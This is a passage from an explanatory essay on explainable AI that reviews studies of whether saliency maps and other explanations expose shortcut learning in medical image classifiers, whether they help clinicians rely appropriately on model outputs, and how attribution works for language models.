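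They built faulty networks on purpose, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For the hands, the network had to put the bones into one of five age groups. The researchers pasted a tag with the letters "MGH" onto the films of children who had not reached puberty, so the tag alone gave away that group. In other versions, the giveaway was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on it, they calculated

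spurious score = share of images that switch to the linked class when someone adds the giveaway

The score was based only on images that had no giveaway and that the network had not already put in that class. A network with a score above 0.85 counted as faulty, and one with a score below 0.1 for every giveaway and class counted as sound.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity index. By their rule of thumb, a value of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. These are the averages for the hand films with the tag as the giveaway:

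| Heatmaps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged films, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged films, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

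A heatmap of a tagged film highlights the tag when the network uses it, but only slightly less when the network doesn't. The heatmap alone can therefore lead an engineer who suspects the tag to conclude wrongly that the network relies on it. Guided backpropagation highlights the tag best, but its heatmaps of untagged films are nearly the same for both networks. This fits the earlier finding that the method tends to outline whatever is in the picture.

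For the other methods, the heatmaps of films without the tag did differ between the faulty and the sound network. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods give no reliable warning, and they are probably right. An engineer normally has no sound network for comparison. Retraining alone can also change an explanation, so even two sound networks can produce different maps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

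The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept, such as a tag, which the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. But when they tested only medical concepts, the faulty and sound networks gave similar results. The other method, influence functions, ranks training images by their effect on a prediction. It also worked only when the researchers knew which images to inspect.

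Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of a dog classifier to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the rest nothing. Everyone then rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings:

| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
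|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from "probably" to the middle of the scale. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model.

A heatmap can show a shortcut only if the image contains it and the user asks about the right class. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to pick images that contain the feature they suspect, but users can't do this if they don't already suspect one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be able to detect them.

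A more recent experiment with sound also supports the hopeful view. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, trained a network to recognise emotions in recorded speech. They then added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording and trained the network again. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the model had improved.

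To explain a recording, they cut it into tenth-of-a-second pieces and silenced different combinations of them, much as LIME hides patches of an image. They then fitted a random forest, rather than LIME's weighted sum, to the network's scores on 3,000 altered copies. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the cough was the most important part of the recording for the corrupted network, while the network trained on clean speech responded most to the word "great".

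Bolaños and colleagues conclude that these explanations would have exposed the fault to a developer who knew nothing about it. That is plausible because anyone who plays the highlighted moment hears a cough. But coughs are short, easy to recognise and present in every "happy" recording. Highlighting a few moments would not reveal a slight hum throughout those recordings, which would be more like the blurred backgrounds. The cough also had some importance for the clean network, so even in this case a highlight did not prove that a network was using a shortcut.

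### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Some clinics check whether their AI systems' heatmaps mark the same place a radiologist would. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that saliency maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays.

Newer models have the same problem. Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. The New Indian Express reports that they compared the models' heatmaps with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of public chest X-rays. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped most with the marked regions, followed by those of MedGemma-4B and two versions of LLaVA.

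A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), describes a further check, in which the researchers made simple templates from the places where each disease usually appears. On typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than these templates, which contain no information about the individual patient. Only the unusual cases gave evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma were locating the disease on the film itself. A model can therefore get a good average overlap by highlighting the usual place every time.

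Two radiologists also rated the heatmaps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful to a doctor, who also looks at the area around an abnormality. However, the heatmaps became less accurate when the researchers removed diagnostic information, so the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap illustrates the diagnosis but is not independent evidence for it.

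Ordinary classifiers also differ a lot in how well they locate different diseases. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings in films from Stanford Hospital. The map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point themselves placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. The convolutional network located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training films, but located thickening of the lung's lining 5.3% of the time at two hospitals in Vietnam. The heart is large and in about the same place on every film, so the 96.4% doesn't show that the network located it by looking for disease.

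*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) found that MedGemma put 3.7% of its attention inside the boxes that marked a finding, less than the 5.2% it put inside boxes placed at random elsewhere. On another set of X-rays, none of the methods tested on vision-language models put more than 22% of a heatmap inside the radiologists' outlines. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays did clearly better than chance, so the task was possible.

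A poor match may mean that the model used the wrong part of the film or that the heatmap is unfaithful, and a plausibility test can't distinguish between the two. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out. Researchers use software to edit one region of a film and confirm that the model's answer depends on that region before they check the heatmap. Eleven attribution methods often missed the region that mattered. The test covers only questions that the model answers correctly, so it provides little evidence about heatmaps for wrong diagnoses, where a doctor might most want one.

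### Testing a suspicion directly

Changing the suspected feature and running the model again is a more reliable test than reading attributions, as the theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues suggests.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models by hiding the region that showed the disease, hiding an irrelevant corner, or swapping the X-ray for another patient's. A model that reads the X-ray should change its answer when the diseased region is hidden and keep it when the corner is hidden. In one test, LLaVA-Med-7B answered all 79 questions correctly but never changed an answer when the diseased region was hidden. A text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of 80 questions correctly without the X-rays, compared with about 76% for always giving the most common answer.

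Measuring accuracy separately for each group of cases requires no editing. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 432 films that showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, reported it on none of the films and explained their answers in fluent anatomical language. An overall score can hide such a failure. If 40 films in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, a model that never reports one is right 96% of the time.

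Testing a model on data from elsewhere can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported on a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Tests at other hospitals showed that it was less reliable than it had seemed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, explain that the network relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital an X-ray came from helped predict the diagnosis.

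Suppose a data set contains 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 1% do. A network identifies the hospital from markers on the X-rays, then gives every X-ray from the first hospital a high score and every one from the second a low score, regardless of what the lungs show. Its AUC on the combined data is 0.78, which looks respectable, but within either hospital it is 0.5, the same as guessing. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal the fault without any new data, as long as the data set records where each X-ray came from.

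Passing a test at a new hospital is weaker evidence than failing one. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data cannot guarantee that a model relies on signs of the disease, because the same shortcut may work there too. The invented pneumonia classifier would do extremely well at a third hospital that put the same metal markers on the films of bedridden patients.

### From a heatmap to an edited film

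The invented classifier shows how these tests can be combined. Suppose the first hospital's staff can't see the formula 4*m* + 0.5*c* and know only that the classifier is right on 90% of their 1,000 test films. They make heatmaps for 50 films it labelled "pneumonia" and 50 it labelled "no pneumonia", using attributions computed against a black baseline. All 50 "pneumonia" maps are brightest in the corner with the marker, while the others are brightest on the lungs.

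A radiologist confirms that nothing in that corner is medically relevant. The staff now suspect the marker, but they can't be sure, because the films with markers all come from the portable machine. Those films may also be blurrier or show the patient at a different angle. So they edit the films, changing one thing at a time:

| Edit | Films edited | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Paint over the marker to match its surroundings | 500 with a marker | 500 |
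| Paint over a patch of the same size in the opposite corner | 500 with a marker | 0 |
| Paste in a marker | 500 without a marker | 500 |
| Swap in the lungs of a patient with the opposite diagnosis | All 1,000 | 0 |

Painting over the opposite corner is a control, because if it had changed many answers, the classifier might have been reacting to painted patches. Pasting in a marker gives a spurious score of 500/500, or 1, above the 0.85 threshold that Adebayo and colleagues used to call a network faulty. The swapped lungs show that the disease has no effect on the answer, which is more worrying than reliance on a marker.

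The staff can then go back to the original test results and split them by marker:

| Group | Films | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, pneumonia | 450 | 450 |
| Marker, no pneumonia | 50 | 0 |
| No marker, pneumonia | 50 | 0 |
| No marker, no pneumonia | 450 | 450 |

The data for this table existed from the start, but nobody had a reason to sort the films by marker until a heatmap suggested it. The table alone would not have proved that the classifier used the marker, since a classifier that used the blur in the portable machine's films could produce the same results.

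Results from real networks are rarely this tidy. If painting over the marker had changed only 300 of the 500 answers, the other 200 would have depended on something else, perhaps the blur. The staff would then make new heatmaps of the painted films and start again. Testing more films also narrows the uncertainty. If they edit 100 randomly chosen films and no answer changes, they can be 95% confident that the edit would change fewer than about 3% of answers overall, because a rate of 3% would produce at least one change in 95% of such tests. With ten films, they could conclude only that the rate is below about 26%.

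### Removing the shortcut

Once the staff have found the shortcut, they could crop the corner off every film and retrain the model. That removes a marker, but not a shortcut that affects the whole image, such as blur or a scanner's contrast. Delzer and Bender compared several other remedies under difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong link between the shortcut and the right answer.

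Some of these remedies need group labels, which record whether each training image contains the shortcut. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its error on the worst group instead of its average error. The X-ray classifier has an average error of 10% but an error of 100% on its worst groups, so under Group DRO it could no longer do well by relying on the marker. Deep feature reweighting takes less compute because it retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.

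Other remedies use explanation methods. P-ClArC looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the shortcut, then removes that direction. If a film produces the numbers (3, 4) and the first number records the marker, P-ClArC changes them to (0, 4). RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.

Delzer and Bender found that the remedies based on explanations generally worked better. They also found that people can rarely label the groups by hand, and that SpRAy, which can label them automatically, struggles when the shortcut is complex or one group is very small. Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. If the hospital keeps 100 of its 1,000 films for choosing between remedies, only about five of them show pneumonia without a marker, so each of those films accounts for about 20 percentage points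 of that group's accuracy.

The most consistent remedy in their comparison was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which needs no group labels. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe how it works:

1. Software produces a realistic version of each training image, changed just enough to alter the network's answer.
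2. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, compares the two images and decides whether the change really altered what the image shows.
3. If it did not, the new image joins the training data with the original label.
4. The network trains again on the larger dataset, and the process repeats.

For a film without a marker, the software would probably add one, since only a marker can change the model's answer. A radiologist would see that the lungs were still healthy and reject the change. The new film would enter the training data labelled "no pneumonia", although it has a marker. With enough of these films, the marker would stop predicting the diagnosis. The radiologist doesn't need to know machine learning or suspect the marker in advance.

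The share of changes that the teacher accepts, called feedback accuracy, is also a better measure of progress than accuracy on held-out films, which contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues add that counterexamples can reveal what a heatmap can't, such as a network's sensitivity to an object's size or to the absence of a feature. But the software must generate realistic images, which is difficult in many fields. Sidney Bender helped develop this remedy and co-wrote the comparison that ranked it first, so a comparison by another team would be stronger evidence.

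It might seem simpler to train the network until its heatmaps look right. This approach, explanation-guided learning, adds a penalty during training:

total error = prediction error + λ × mismatch between the heatmap and the region a person marked

The number λ sets how much weight the heatmap gets. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested it on small pictures of clothes that they placed on photographic backgrounds. They added a shortcut that predicted the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a matching kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. They measured accuracy on pictures where the shortcut appeared at random.

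Penalising heatmaps that strayed from the clothes made the maps look much better and raised the share of importance on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut's help rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the clothes raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it helped less against the tint, which also covers the clothes. Even these gains are probably slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ using the same test accuracy that they report.

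If the hospital trained a network this way, its heatmaps could move from the corner to the lungs while the marker still determined many of the answers. The staff would have to paint over the marker again to check whether the network still relied on it.

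## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an output?

The researchers who found the tag on the horse pictures could edit images and run the model again, but a doctor who receives one X-ray with the answer "pneumonia" has to decide about one patient, often within minutes. An explanation helps the doctor if it lets them tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure it with two rates:

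agreement = share of the model's right answers that the person adopts

recovery = share of the model's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one

If the model is right in a share p of cases, the person's accuracy is

p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

Suppose doctors accept 80% of a classifier's yes-or-no answers, whether right or wrong, and a heatmap makes the answers more convincing, so that they accept 95%. The heatmap has taught them nothing about which answers are wrong, but it can still raise their accuracy:

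| Share of answers that are right | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 74% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 38% | 32% |

In a study that used only correct outputs, this heatmap would look like a success. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include wrong outputs and report agreement and recovery separately. They also need a group that sees the prediction without the explanation, so that they don't credit the explanation with the prediction's effect. A placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the model, is a further safeguard. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 607 papers that tested explanations on people and criticise most of the studies for shortcomings such as a missing baseline or placebo.

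### Heatmaps of a biased model

A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan included both wrong outputs and a comparison group. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states answered an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. The survey gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

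The clinicians judged two patients without any AI as a baseline. They judged six more with a model's ratings, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. They judged the last patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and not the lungs. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

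| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, ratings only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, ratings and heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, ratings and heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model. The confidence interval for that gain is −2.7 to 7.2, so it could be due to chance. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians with heatmaps would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI.

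Most of the loss came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly cleared. They accepted diagnoses that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the bad heatmaps to be obvious, with the model "completely focused on areas of the chest X-rays unrelated to the clinical condition". The team had expected the clinicians to notice and disregard the ratings.

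Unfaithful heatmaps probably did not cause this, since the bright areas fitted what the researchers had trained the model to predict. The clinicians had correct information and did not act on it. To treat a bright collarbone as a warning, a clinician has to know that brightness marks what the model used and then conclude that the rating is worthless, even if pneumonia is plausible in an 85-year-old. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so many had no reason to draw that conclusion. This fits the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people rejected a faulty model only if they had been warned about spurious signals and saw concept scores. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may need more practice with explanations, and that text might work better than pictures.

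The survey was conducted online rather than in a hospital, and its participants were younger than average. Specialists in reading images might also understand heatmaps better than these participants, who treat patients. But when Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so the result concerns heatmaps as a form of advice, regardless of the formula used to produce them.

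### What a heatmap adds to the prediction

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe the study of the 92 radiologists and a systematic review of 51 other studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven of the 51 (73%) tested attribution methods, most often Grad-CAM. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in only eight. These ratings add up to 52, so one of the counts is probably wrong. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten participants or fewer, and the reviewers gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten, regardless of its design.

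They also recorded whether explanations helped, counting only studies that measured the outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the bottom row covers recovery from the model's mistakes, which just six studies measured. It is hard to tell from the trust figures alone whether explanations help, because an explanation that raises trust in wrong answers does harm. In a study of six clinicians, explanations raised confidence in both the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

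The 23 positive results for diagnosis may also be due in large part to the AI's prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans without help, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. Without the middle step, the map would have appeared to add 6 points. It added 0.8 points, or about seven of 875 readings, which was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse.

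Those totals do not show what happened when the model was wrong. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, chose their test cases to find out. They showed 31 medical geneticists 18 photographs of children's faces, and the geneticists had to pick one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". The model was wrong about six of the photographs. Each geneticist answered once without help and again after seeing the model's probabilities. A random subset also saw saliency maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth. These are the average changes between the two answers, with confidence measured on a scale from −2 to 2:

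| | Probabilities only (18 people) | Probabilities and maps (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the model was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Right answers when the model was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the model was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the model was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

When the model was wrong, geneticists with maps became less confident, though their accuracy fell as much as that of geneticists without maps. The groups were so small that the confidence figures are only weak evidence that the maps raised doubts. But the experiment shows why asking people how confident they are can't replace measuring their decisions.

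More detail doesn't seem to help either. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast cancer with increasingly elaborate explanations, from a confidence score to maps that located the tumour. They did best with the simplest explanation. Clinicians may not use heatmaps to check the AI's advice. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked doctors' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to an explanation when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

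### Explanations that name clinical features

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had a better result with skin cancer in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles on 16 magnified images, first with the AI's prediction and then with an explanation added. The dermatologists' average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the melanomas and the moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

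Chanda and colleagues gave dermatologists a different kind of explanation from the neurosurgeons' map. They used a concept bottleneck model trained on features that dermatologists had marked and labelled in images of moles and melanomas, so its explanations named features that dermatologists use themselves and showed where the model had found them. A reader can look at the place and decide whether the named feature is there, but has much less to disagree with when a map only marks a bright patch without naming what the model found there.

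Studies of prostate MRI support this. In Gulum and colleagues (2024), ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023) gave seven radiologists explanations based on clinical concepts for the same task and reported better understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one.

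That may be right, but the dermatology result is weak support for it. The gain was only about half an image per dermatologist, and part of it could come from a second look, since the dermatologists saw the same images both times, with the explanation always second. A group that saw the images twice with only the prediction would have shown how much. The neurosurgeons also looked at their scans repeatedly, though, and gained almost nothing at the step that added a map.

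Ud Din and colleagues see similar promise in explanations that use examples, such as images of comparable patients or counterfactuals. In one study of 16 readers, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched whether the AI was correct. Readers compare alternatives in these designs, which could make them less likely to accept an answer passively. But both studies were very small. The strongest evidence the review cites for counterfactuals comes from 118 people who were not medical experts, and its main results are for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

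### Explanations in words

Cohen and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on university students, using two tasks. One was a set of visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has a missing panel. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a heatmap made by occlusion or a written explanation from a language model. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

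In the next experiment, 100 other students each solved ten puzzles. One group of 20 worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw AI answers, six of them right and four wrong, and got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%. No type of explanation produced significantly better accuracy than the AI's answers alone.

Students who saw written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 AI mistakes (16.2%), while students who saw the model's probability for every option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). The test across the four groups gave p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Cohen and colleagues do not claim a difference. With 20 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect one. The result neither shows that written explanations hide mistakes nor rules it out.

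The other task gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in which they had to reason about a short written argument. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong:

| Students saw the prediction and | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
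| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised both agreement and recovery, as appropriate reliance requires. Students who saw them were the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The difference in accuracy is clearly significant. The evidence for recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

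Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument because the reader can follow it back to the text of the question. On the puzzles, students had to translate the words back into shapes. The dermatologists could likewise check a named feature against the image. But the two tasks used different AI models, and the LSAT model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so those probabilities would be a poor warning of errors. The experiments can't separate these causes. The participants were science and engineering students, so experts might react differently.

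### Reading a simple model

If people struggle with heatmaps, they might do better with a model they can read in full. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using models that estimate New York apartment prices. Each model was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the estimate.

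People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimate for a new apartment, so they understood it, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. Seeing a model's weights also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for example on an apartment with an unusual combination of features. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from the unusual combination.

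A readable model can help people inspect it before use and still not help the person who uses it later, so the apartment experiment doesn't contradict the pneumonia case. In the pneumonia case, researchers and doctors found the asthma rule by studying the readable model itself, with time to ask whether each rule made medical sense. In the apartment experiment, people had to catch a bad output while also making their own estimate.

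### Showing doubt, or showing nothing

Clinicians seem to want to know how sure a model is. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons five mock-up displays for an AI that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. On a five-point satisfaction scale, a map of the AI's certainty scored highest, at 4.18, and a saliency map scored lowest, at 3.62. The displays used made-up values and the surgeons made no decisions with them, so the ratings measure which displays surgeons prefer, not whether those displays would help them.

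Software can also use the model's certainty directly. Cohen and colleagues took the answers of students who had seen probabilities for the puzzles and calculated the results under a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% and agreement to 95.0%, while recovery would have fallen slightly, to 31.2%. The gain therefore came from stopping students from overruling good answers. The study did not test the rule on a new group of people.

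A system can also withhold doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions with no AI, with all of its predictions, or with a subset of potentially harmful predictions removed. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, but clinicians missed more patients who needed attention (false negatives). The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the true diagnoses and then deliberately adding some errors. A hospital doesn't have the true diagnoses in advance, so the results would depend on how well the model's own certainty identifies its mistakes.

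### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", that suggested a test on people. The researchers read these, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually run such a test.

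The true share of papers that tested their methods on people is almost certainly higher, because the search counted a paper as untested if its abstract didn't use one of the search terms. Pičulin and colleagues found 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128. If all 607 belonged among the 18,254, the share would be about 3.3%. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. They acknowledge that their own search is imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Some papers don't need a test on people because they only study the mathematics of a method, but nearly half of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts mentioned such tests had not run one.

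Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and many others recruited college students to judge tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Some researchers asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable?", or compared their explanation with one that had obvious logical flaws. Participants can answer yes to that question, or prefer the better-written explanation, without having to spot a wrong output.

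## How are language models explained?

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of answers, so an explanation has one score to account for. A language model writes its answer as text, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The new token then joins the input for the next step, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

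P(response) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". If it gave "Austin" a probability of 0.9 and "Houston" 0.05, about one run in twenty would produce "Houston". Attribution could explain why each city had its probability, but not why a particular run produced "Houston", because the software draws the token at random from those probabilities.

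An attribution method needs a specific output to explain, which for a language model could be the next token, one sentence of a long response, or the final answer however it is worded. The choice changes the result. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model replies, "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin." By the time the model reaches "Austin", its input includes the word "Texas". Deleting "Dallas" from the question while keeping the reply so far would hardly affect "Austin", so "Dallas" would get almost no credit for that word, though it would get a lot for the reply as a whole.

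### Attribution to words and passages

The simplest way to test whether "Dallas" affects the answer is to remove it, much as occlusion covers part of a photograph. But the prompt is then ungrammatical, and that alone might change the answer. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" keeps the prompt grammatical, and the answer becomes "Sacramento".

When a model answers from supplied documents, users usually want to know which passage the answer came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the answer much as LIME would, by removing random sentences and fitting a weighted sum of those that remain. As *SelfCite* (2025) explains, the sum predicts the log odds of the original response, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model would generate it. Unlike a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1, log odds can take any value. A penalty pushes small weights to zero.

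Suppose the documents contain "The capital of Texas is Austin" and "Dallas is famous for barbecue". A weak model might give "Austin" a probability of 0.9 when the first sentence is present and 0.1 when it isn't. The log odds are then 2.2 and −2.2, so before the penalty the first sentence gets a weight of 4.4 and the second gets 0. A stronger model that learned the capital during training might give 0.9 whichever sentences are present, and both weights would be 0. That is the right result if the goal is to learn what the model used, but it would confuse a reader looking for a source to cite.

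*ContextCite* lists other weaknesses. Sentences depend on each other, so if the documents read "Dallas is in Texas. Its capital is Austin", removing the first sentence leaves "its" with nothing to refer to. The method also misses indirect reliance, as in the reply where "Texas" came first. Attributing a response also takes 32 times as much computation as generating it.

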